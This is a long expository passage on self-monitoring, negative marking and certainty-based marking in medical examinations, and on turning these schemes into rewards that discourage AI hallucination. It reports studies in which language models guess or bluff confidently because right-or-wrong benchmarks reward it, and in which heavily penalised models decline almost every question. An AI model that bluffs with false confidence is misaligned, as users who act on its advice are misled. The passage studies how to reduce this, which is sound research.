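In 2007, Eva and Regehr argued that researchers had been testing *self-assessment* when they should have been testing *self-monitoring*. Self-assessment is a judgement of one's general ability. A doctor asked how good she is with chest pain would have to remember hundreds of patients and average her performance, often without knowing what happened to them afterwards. Self-monitoring is noticing trouble in the case at hand, as when she hesitates over a man with a new hip and decides to look something up.

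Their experiment suggested that people are reasonably good at the latter. Participants took longer over questions they went on to get wrong, and when allowed to skip questions, they avoided ones they would probably have missed. They also chose between subject areas in a sensible order, given their accuracy in each. Because this evidence comes from what people did, it does not depend on how modest they were willing to sound.

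Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in a wider review titled *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, that people predict their success on individual questions far more accurately than their overall performance. They explain that self-monitoring can fail because people cannot inspect the quality of their knowledge directly, so they rely on cues that are often helpful but sometimes misleading. A doctor who goes by how easily a diagnosis comes to mind, for example, will have no warning when the wrong one comes easily. Even though Meyer and Singh's internists were judging individual cases, they missed most of their errors on the hard ones.

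Self-monitoring is a better target for a reward than general self-assessment. A grader scores one response at a time and can use an answer key to check whether the doubt in that response was justified. Schemes that reward stated confidence are based on this check. A general self-assessment gives the grader much less to score. A model could memorise the correct figure for its accuracy in cardiology, and the figure would go out of date as training continued. The developer also doesn't need the model's estimate, because a cardiology test will measure its accuracy.

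Training can teach a model to tell when it is wrong only if some internal signal distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Without that signal, the best it can learn is to state its average accuracy every time, like the adviser that always said 72%. Longer response times suggest that people have such a signal. A language model may have a rough equivalent in how much its answers to a repeated question vary, since guesses often vary more than answers it knows. Before training, a developer could check whether this variation predicts errors on questions with known answers.

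### The script concordance test

Many professional questions have no single right answer. Medical educators developed the script concordance test for such questions. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new piece of information, then rates how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how many members of an expert panel chose the same rating.

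For the man with chest pain after a hip replacement, the possible diagnosis might be a clot in the lung, and the new information might be a normal oxygen level. Suppose ten experts answer as in the table. The usual scoring method gives full credit for the most popular rating. Any other rating earns a fraction of that credit, equal to the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

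| Rating | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less likely) | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 (less likely) | 6 | 1 |
| 0 (no change) | 3 | 0.5 |
| +1 or +2 (more likely) | 0 | 0 |

Candidates therefore get some credit for a view that a minority of experts share. But if the panel misjudges what a normal oxygen level means, candidates have to make the same mistake to score well. Candidates also don't state how likely they are to be right, so the test measures how they revise a judgement and cannot measure calibration.

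*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises the main study of language models on this test. McCoy and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with students, residents and senior doctors on 750 questions collected from ten international datasets. The models, including those trained to reason at length before answering, did considerably worse than on ordinary multiple-choice examinations. They chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely, treating weak evidence as if it were decisive.

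*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to real emergency-department records. Its test has 787 questions across 194 cases, and new evidence arrives in stages, as it would in a hospital. The researchers scored eight models with weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes near misses less than larger differences. A score of 1 means identical ratings, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Seven of the models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.65 and 0.69. When the researchers added a physician's explanation of what the new evidence meant, the same seven scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Some of this gain may have occurred because the explanations pointed to the diagnosis that mattered most.

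GPT-5.2 moved a diagnosis up or down 354 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 418 times in its ordinary version and 737 times in the version that reasons first. Overreacting to evidence may therefore depend on the model and its settings. More reasoning did not improve either model's agreement with the physicians.

Two emergency physicians who rated the evidence independently gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues had a third physician settle disagreements, because the traditional large panel would have taken too much expert time. A developer who used the test as a reward would have the same problem. If only one or two experts rated each question, training would push the model towards those experts' personal habits as well as good judgement.

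### How language models express doubt

A model can do well on final diagnoses but handle uncertainty poorly earlier in a case. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model matched or exceeded physicians at text-based triage and reasoning under uncertainty. In the same year, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did best on final diagnosis and treatment, and worst at the start, when they should have kept several diagnoses open but tended to settle on one too soon.

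Ordinary users rarely ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording helps. They asked five models with downloadable parameters 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

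When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the other questions, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. Across both versions, the models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The AUROC for hedging was 0.56, barely better than adviser A's. Rewarding hedges would make them more common, but that would help users only if the increase came mainly on wrong answers.

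The set-up may have made the models sound surer than usual. Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones, but more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Only 28 of the 142 questions tested clinical knowledge, and two tested law.

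Two questions are far too few to show whether models know when their legal answers are wrong. A developer could get better evidence from decided cases that were not in the model's training data. The model would read each file as it stood before trial and estimate the probability that the claimant would win, and the developer would compare these estimates with the verdicts.

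## Penalties for wrong answers in examinations and AI tests

Someone who can tell that an answer is probably wrong may still give it if the marking scheme makes guessing worthwhile. Many examinations give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so candidates lose nothing by guessing. *Negative marking* takes marks away for wrong answers but not for blanks. It makes "I don't know" the better choice only if the penalty is large enough.

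### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ marks. If a candidate's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p − λ(1 − p) marks on average. Answering is therefore better than leaving a blank when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), the *confidence threshold*.

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold | Average mark if 30% sure | If 70% sure | If 95% sure |
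|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.07 | +0.60 | +0.93 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 80% | −2.50 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −2.00 | +0.50 |

Examiners can set the same thresholds without deducting marks. If a correct answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, candidates should answer when they are more than 75% sure, just as they should with a 3-mark penalty. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can decline to classify an input.

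The calculation assumes that candidates want the highest average mark, which isn't always true. Suppose a candidate is one mark short of a pass, with one question left and a 30% chance of getting it right. With a penalty of 1, answering lowers her mark by 0.4 on average but raises her chance of passing from zero to 30%, so she should guess.

*Formula scoring* is a form of negative marking that makes blind guessing worth zero on average. On a question with k options, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(k − 1), so answering gains marks on average whenever the chance of being right is above 1/k, the chance of guessing right at random. Suppose the doctor on the night shift gets a question about chest pain with four options and can rule out only one. Her chance of guessing right is one in three, and with a penalty of 1/3, a guess earns her 1/9 of a mark on average. If she can rule out two options,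 it earns 1/3 of a mark. Because any partial knowledge makes guessing worthwhile, even when a candidate is more likely to be wrong than right, formula scoring gives candidates little reason to admit doubt.

Several large examinations have penalized wrong answers or given equivalent credit for questions left blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the Indian entrance examinations JEE, NEET and GATE and the American AMC mathematics competitions. It also lists the SAT, the AP and the GRE, American tests that had penalties in earlier years.

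### Language models on the Spanish residency examination

Doctors who want specialty training in Spain take a national multiple-choice examination, the MIR. A right answer scores 3, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. The penalty is therefore 1/3 of the credit for a right answer, and the confidence threshold for answering is 25%. Since the questions now have four options, this is formula scoring.

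In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 questions from eight years of the examination. They chose models that could run on a single workstation, which a hospital could own. When the three larger models answered every question, they would have ranked between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose almost any specialty.

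The researchers then checked whether the models could have done better by leaving some questions blank. They did not tell the models about the penalty. For each answer, they took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option and looked up how often the model had been right on the other seven papers when it was about equally confident. They would have counted the answer as a blank if this rate was below 25%, but it never was for any model on any paper.

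This is because, as the table shows, each model was right more than 25% of the time even on the tenth of questions where it was least confident. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, give the change in score per 100 questions from leaving that tenth blank.

| Model | Right overall | Right on least confident tenth | Change with penalty of 1/3 | Change with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
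| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 38.7% | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 36.8% | −1.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 44.5% | −2.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 30.3% | −0.7 | +3.9 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80 (0.76 for the smallest model), better than adviser B's 0.72 in the earlier example. Leaving their least confident answers blank would not have raised their scores under the examination's own penalty, but all four would have scored higher by doing so with a penalty of 1. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that the examination's penalty is too mild to reward leaving answers blank when confidence is low, and point out that a wrong recommendation in a clinic can do far more harm than referring the case.

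Two of the models, Gemma and MedGemma, differ only in MedGemma's extra medical training. MedGemma was less overconfident, which a developer looking only at calibration would have seen as an improvement, but it was also 2.3 percentage points less accurate and no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model can also earn marks for the right option while reasoning badly. When the researchers asked for a reason for or against each option, between 13% and 38% of a model's right answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting another option. These percentages are uncertain because another language model judged the reasons and no doctor checked its judgments. All four models also answered the main questions without reasoning first, and larger models or ones that reason at length may behave differently.

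### What a penalty costs cautious candidates

Under negative marking, people with the same knowledge can get different marks. Suppose two candidates for the Spanish examination, where a right answer earns one mark, have each narrowed 20 questions down to two options. If the bolder candidate guesses on all 20 and the more cautious one leaves them blank, the first gains about 6.7 marks on average and the second gains none.

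This 6.6-mark difference could affect a career. By Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues' estimates for the 2023 examination, a score of 137.3 would have ranked about 2,284th and 130.7 about 3,029th, roughly 750 places lower. If one group of candidates is more cautious on average than another with the same knowledge, it will rank lower, and the examiners may think that it knows less.

On these grounds, formula scoring is hard to justify. It puts cautious candidates at a disadvantage and does little to encourage them to admit what they don't know, because the best strategy is still to answer nearly every question. If the aim is to rank people by knowledge, it is fairer to count right answers and tell everyone to guess when unsure.

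A larger penalty gives candidates a real reason to leave blanks, but they also lose more marks if they misjudge their chances of being right. With a penalty of 4 marks, a candidate who is right 85% of the time but feels only 70% sure will leave questions blank and lose an average of 0.25 marks on each. One who is right 70% of the time but feels 85% sure will answer them and lose an average of 0.5 marks on each. The examination therefore also measures how well candidates judge their own knowledge, which is a flaw in a test of anatomy but could be an advantage in a test of whether a doctor knows when to ask for help.

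Developers have less reason than examiners to worry about fairness. An AI adviser's willingness to guess is one of the things they want to change, and no person loses a training post if a cautious version of the model scores badly. Fairness becomes a concern again when people compare models, because one score combines how much a model knows with how readily it answers. Publishing coverage, the share of questions a model answers, next to the score would separate the two.

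### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards bluffing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give models the same incentive to guess as examinations with no penalty for wrong answers. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Right-or-wrong grading sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so even guesses like these score better on average than abstaining. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing useful.

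Kalai and colleagues attribute the fact that models start making things up partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The model cannot reliably learn facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, which favour models that guess.

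In their table of ten popular benchmarks, nine give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR mainly use multiple-choice questions.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH compare the final answer with a key, and Humanity's Last Exam does so for questions without options.
- IFEval uses a program to check whether a response followed instructions.
- SWE-bench runs tests on the model's code.

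The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. A response that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair one that contains made-up information.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

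OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a few extra tests will not help much if the main benchmarks still reward lucky guesses. Ravikumar acknowledges that developers have already made models better at abstaining by training them for honesty, without any change to the main benchmarks, but thinks such training narrows the gap without closing it. Developers who design a reward can set the penalty for wrong answers themselves, without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

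### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in each question. For a threshold of 75%, the question would include an instruction that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and the number of points lost for a mistake. The first version of the paper gives this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the Nature version uses. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would score lower on average if it followed the instruction to abstain than if it answered.

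The main reason for stating the penalty is that no single value suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, models cannot adapt to it, and the choice of penalty can decide which model wins, as Ravikumar shows by re-scoring SimpleQA results from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview came first of eight models with a penalty of 1, but fifth with a penalty of 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which declined 75% of the questions, rose from fourth to first. All eight scored below zero with both penalties, which is worse than the zero they would have got by declining every question.

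In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four more recent models. They added the marking scheme to the SimpleQA questions, describing it as partial credit for abstaining. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
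|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score, and the check improved it further. But a developer who judged the check by the usual measure, accuracy with no marking scheme in the question, would have rejected it, because it also removed some right answers. For example, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%.

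The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They were too confident to apply the rule well, even when it was given to them.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found that models responded even less to the size of the penalty. They removed the right option from mathematics questions and let six models either abstain or pick one of the remaining wrong options. They looked at the questions each model had consistently got right in their original form. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time with a penalty of 0.5 and 13.2% with a penalty of 2. No model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points across the three penalties tested.

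This may be partly because the penalties were small. If a right answer is worth 4 marks, as in the main set-up, a model should answer when it is more than 11% sure with a penalty of 0.5, or more than 33% sure with a penalty of 2, so a model that was 50% sure should have answered in both cases. The wording of the instructions made a much bigger difference. Telling GPT-5-mini to abstain if none of the options was valid cut its rate of wrong picks from 23.5% to 12.8%.

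Stating a penalty in a test does not settle how an AI adviser should handle ordinary questions, which come without one. The man with chest pain will not tell the adviser how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely give such a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to normal use. The developer would have to choose thresholds for users, probably a much higher one for questions about chest pain than for questions about pillows.

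### AI tests that penalize errors

The best-known AI test with a penalty for wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It asks difficult factual questions in six areas, including health and law. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer carries no penalty, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Scores run from −100 to 100.

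When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had positive scores, the highest being Gemini 3 Pro's 13. Scores were much higher by October 2026, with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listing Gemini 4 Carbon first at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The rise cannot be due to easier questions, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it than on the original.

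Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the test but ranks only third on net score. The published figures are enough to estimate how Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon got their scores, and how the two would compare under other penalties if each still answered the same questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
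| Declined or partly answered | about 36% | about 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | about 40 | about −20 |

Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, perhaps partly by guessing, but it also gives about four or five times as many wrong ones. Fable would suit a quiz team, but a patient who couldn't check the answers would be better off with Carbon. The comparison with a penalty of 4 may be unfair to Fable, which might decline to answer more often if told about the higher penalty.

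Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used a penalty of 4 for wrong answers to test three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. An AI adviser that looks up published guidance would work similarly. The researchers uploaded 1,000 documents, one for each question, but 18 did not contain the answer. For those 18 questions, any reply other than declining to answer counted as an error, even if it was true, because the products were supposed to rely on the documents.

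Google's product had the highest ordinary accuracy, 96.8%, but still answered 98.1% of the time when the documents lacked the answer. OpenAI's product answered 22.2% of the time in those cases and ranked first once the penalty applied. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product ranked third overall but answered least often when it should have declined (16.7%). There were only 18 such questions, each asked three times, so the difference between 22.2% and 16.7% could easily be due to chance.

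All of these tests treat every wrong answer as equally bad and give every refusal the same mark, whether or not it comes with a useful referral.

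## Marks that depend on stated certainty

When wrong answers carry a fixed penalty, a doubtful candidate can either answer or leave the question blank. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995), by the University College London physiologist Gardner-Medwin, described a third option, giving an answer and stating how sure you are of it. Medical students there have used his scheme, now called certainty-based marking, since 1994. After each answer, the student picks one of three certainty levels, which sets both the reward and the penalty.

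| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

Suppose the doctor on the night shift once answered a true-or-false question about whether a normal oxygen level rules out a clot in the lung. She correctly answered "false" but was only 70% sure. An answer given with 70% certainty earns an average of 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3, so level 2 was her best choice.

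Levels 1 and 2 give the same average mark when p = 4p − 2, so p is about 67%. Levels 2 and 3 give the same average when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, so p is 80%. Both thresholds follow the formula for a fixed penalty, λ/(1 + λ). Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so λ is 2. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong, so λ is 4.

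Students get the best expected score under this scheme by reporting their true confidence, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*. A student who answers by tossing a coin averages −1.5 marks at level 3, compared with 0.5 at level 1. Understating confidence also lowers the expected score, since a student who is 95% sure averages 2.55 marks at level 3 but only 0.95 at level 1. With only three levels, students can report which band their confidence falls in, but not whether they are 85% or 99% sure.

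Level 1 never loses marks, so a student always does at least as well by answering at level 1 as by leaving a blank. The scheme therefore rewards students for attempting every question and labelling their certainty honestly. This is harmless in an examination, where nobody acts on the answers, but riskier for an AI adviser. A man with chest pain may decide to rest because the adviser told him "probably a strain (low certainty)". *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) describes seminars at Imperial that linked the levels to what the student would do next, such as being willing to proceed or needing to confirm. An adviser's labels would probably need a similar link to action.

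### Similar schemes that reward bluffing

Small changes to the penalties can remove the incentive to be honest. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* discusses a scheme with the same rewards of 1, 2 and 3 but penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Each step up in level adds one mark if the answer is right and takes one away if it is wrong, so anyone more than 50% sure should claim level 3, and anyone less sure should leave a blank. Levels 1 and 2 are never the best choice, and a student who used them honestly would score lower than a brash student with the same knowledge.

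The right penalties also depend on the type of question. On a true/false question, nobody should be less than 50% sure of their chosen answer, so thresholds of 67% and 80% divide the range fairly evenly. On a question with five options or a free-text answer, a candidate's best answer may have only a 30% chance of being right. For such questions, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which lower the thresholds to 50% and 75%. A developer would also have to choose penalties to suit the questions, since most questions to an AI adviser have more than two possible answers.

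### The same answer under the Brier score

Other proper scoring rules use an exact probability instead of a level. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the doctor says she is 70% sure that the statement about oxygen is false, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, because she is right. If she had been wrong, she would have scored 0.7² = 0.49.

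Someone whose answers are right 70% of the time gets an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 if they state 70% certainty and 0.25 if they state 90%. In general, someone who is right with probability p and states q has an average score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p.

Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, derived another rule, under which a right answer earns a mark equal to the stated confidence. They set the penalty for a wrong answer so that stating confidence honestly gives the best average mark and an honest blind guess averages zero. The table compares the three rules, using their penalties for questions with four options.

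| Stated confidence | UCL mark: right / wrong | Brier score: right / wrong | Karlsson and Lunander: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.50 / −0.24 |
| 70% | 2 / −2 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.70 / −0.55 |
| 90% | 3 / −6 | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.90 / −1.45 |
| 99% | 3 / −6 | 0.0001 / 0.98 | 0.99 / −3.66 |

Under all three rules, stating certainty honestly gives the best expected mark, but the penalties for confident errors differ. A wrong answer given with 99% certainty loses as many marks as one given with 90% certainty under the UCL scheme, slightly more under the Brier score, and about two and a half times as many under Karlsson and Lunander's rule. Their formula would make the penalty infinite at 100%, so they capped it at 5 marks. A developer who is particularly worried about confident but wrong advice might prefer a rule like theirs, although a few extreme penalties could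 then dominate the average score.

### Results in medical examinations

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared the scheme with a plain count of right answers in 17 UCL medical examinations. Each examination had 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students, who had practised the scheme with feedback. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.924 for the certainty marks and 0.887 for the plain count. Gardner-Medwin also split each examination into odd and even questions to test how well scores on one half predicted scores on the other.

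| Score on one half | Score on the other half | Correlation, all students | Correlation, bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty marks | Right answers | 0.829 | 0.460 |
| Certainty marks | Certainty marks | 0.859 | 0.560 |

The middle row is the stronger evidence that certainty marks measure knowledge better than the plain count does. It shows that they were slightly better at predicting how many questions a student would get right. The higher reliability and the last row do not prove that certainty marks measure knowledge better, because a habit such as boldness would also show up in both halves. In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (2013), Gardner-Medwin added a bonus for well-placed certainty to the plain count. The bonus improved reliability as much as 57% more questions would have, but increased the power to predict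 right answers by only 16%.

In most cases, students' accuracy at each certainty level fell within the range where that level was the best choice. When it did not, the analysis re-marked those answers at the level that suited the student's accuracy, which raised scores by an average of 1.2%. The correction exceeded 2% for underconfidence on 18% of papers and for overconfidence on 3.1%. It protects students from failing because they misjudged their certainty, but it also restores much of what they lost by misjudging, so a developer should leave it out of a reward.

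Gardner-Medwin's 1995 paper reports results from 107 anonymous practice sessions in physiology. Students were right 56% of the time at certainty level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, all within the ideal ranges. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was less impressive. The figures imply an AUROC of about 0.65, between advisers A and B in the earlier example, and part of this discrimination may come from pooling strong students with weak ones.

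### The Tehran comparison

Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie, in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)* (2025), marked 935 papers from ten epidemiology tests in Tehran using both certainty marks and a plain count of right answers. The average score was 12.3 out of 20 with certainty marks and 13.1 with the plain count. Switching from the plain count to certainty marks turned 85 of the 794 passes into fails and 34 of the 141 fails into passes. The paper's conclusion that certainty-based marking gave higher average scores and pass rates contradicts these results.

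The study is a poor test of the UCL scheme because it used penalties of 0, 1 and 2 for wrong answers. Each step up in certainty gains one mark if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong, so both thresholds are 50% and the middle level is never the best choice. Rashidi and colleagues chose milder penalties because they thought UCL's would discourage students from claiming high certainty.

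The published scores fit a scale that runs from 0 for the worst possible total to 20 for the best. On this scale, a student who claimed the highest certainty for every answer would get the same score as from the plain count. Claiming less certainty lowers the score when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. The lower average therefore means that students lost more marks by claiming less certainty on right answers than they gained by doing so on wrong ones. Rashidi and colleagues had no other measure of competence, so they could not tell whether the 34 deserved to pass or the 85 to fail.

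### Whether the marks reflect personality

In his book chapter, Gardner-Medwin reports no significant difference between 190 women and 141 men in accuracy at any certainty level, in practice or in examinations, although critics often suggest that certainty-based marking favours bold candidates, and men in particular. In the earlier practice data, men chose level 3 for 58% of questions and women for 31%. Comparing only these rates could mislead, because men also got more questions right and the two groups were about equally accurate within each level.

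*Analysis of Confidence Rating Pilot Data*, by Tiffin and Paton, examines applicants to British medical schools who rated their confidence on part of the UKCAT admissions test between 2013 and 2016. Men, people who spoke English as a second language and those from non-selective schools were more overconfident, even after adjustment for their scores on that part. The ratings earned no marks, so applicants had little reason to make them accurate.

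Marking by stated certainty does not remove the effect of students' attitudes to risk. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, modelled the choices of 334 physiotherapy students in six examinations. Students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. This fits a common pattern in which people avoid risks when the odds are good and take them when the odds are bad.

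Karlsson and Lunander found the opposite pattern among 126 statistics students who took a 20-question test after a 15-minute briefing. The students were typically overconfident when they stated high confidence and underconfident when they stated low confidence. The typical student lost about one point by misjudging their confidence, but one lost nearly 42. The test had no pass mark. They suggest, without having tested it, that a pass mark could lead weak candidates to overstate their certainty, much as it can make guessing worthwhile under a fixed penalty.

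Gardner-Medwin replies that a student who is consistently overconfident or underconfident has a real problem, especially in medicine, and that feedback can correct it. Like a large fixed penalty, marking by stated certainty is reasonable for testing whether people know their limits, but not for measuring knowledge alone.

### Practice and uptake

Candidates need practice to use the scheme well, and practice on one type of question may not carry over to another. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin report that students tended to be overconfident in practice tests with several options per question. Students who had correctly ruled out some options may have felt too sure about their choice among the rest. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj found in *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (2022) that 78% of students in Ljubljana thought the scheme fair and 94% thought it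 useful, but they would need more practice before it counted towards grades.

A single exposure seems to do little. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (2019), Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues gave each of 389 students in Nijmegen the UCL marks in one of 13 practice modules. The students' examination scores on that module's topic did not improve, but the examination had only five or six questions on each topic, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Of those who answered a survey, 43% wanted the scheme in future modules and 33% did not want to use it again.

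Few universities have adopted certainty-based marking, although Gardner-Medwin and Curtin say it usually gets an enthusiastic reception at conferences. One problem is that the marks look low. A student who gets 80% of questions right typically earns only about half of the maximum. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use the online course platform, recommends reporting accuracy plus a bonus. If a student with 80% accuracy averages 1.5 marks per question, when using one certainty level throughout would have earned 1.2, the difference adds 3 percentage points and the student gets 83%. This also separates what students know from how well they judge their own knowledge. Reusing questions is another problem, because students can be certain of answers they have already seen.

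None of these studies followed students into clinical work to see whether practice with certainty marks made them better calibrated there. The nearest evidence, from the admissions test, is not encouraging. Tiffin and Paton measured how well each applicant's confidence tracked their chance of getting each question right. Among those who entered medical school, this measure did not predict examination results or whether they passed either of the first two years at the first attempt.

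## Turning these marking schemes into rewards for AI training

Developers can use an examination's marking scheme as a reward almost unchanged. A program gives each response the mark a candidate would have received. Researchers have tried a fixed penalty for wrong answers, marks based on stated confidence, and a confidence threshold that the user sets in the question. Each can reduce bluffing, but small changes to the reward or the training algorithm can stop it from working.

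### A fixed penalty for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty, so each copy had only one confidence threshold to learn. By the formula for examinations, a model that loses 5 points for a wrong answer should answer only when it is more than 83% sure.

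For their medical experiment, they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA collection. The table shows how the copies did on 4,183 new questions.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
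| 2 | 67% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% |

All three penalized copies were right more often than their thresholds required. The same was true on MedQA, a set of much longer questions about individual patients, which the copies had not seen in training. But in avoiding errors, they also lost many right answers. Per hundred questions, the penalty of 5 removed 49 of the 50 wrong answers and 44 of the 50 right ones.

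With a penalty of 10, the model declined 99.6% of the questions. This was reasonable for such a weak model, because no copy's accuracy reached the 91% threshold. A developer who sets the penalty only by how harmful an error would be may therefore get a model that hardly answers anything.

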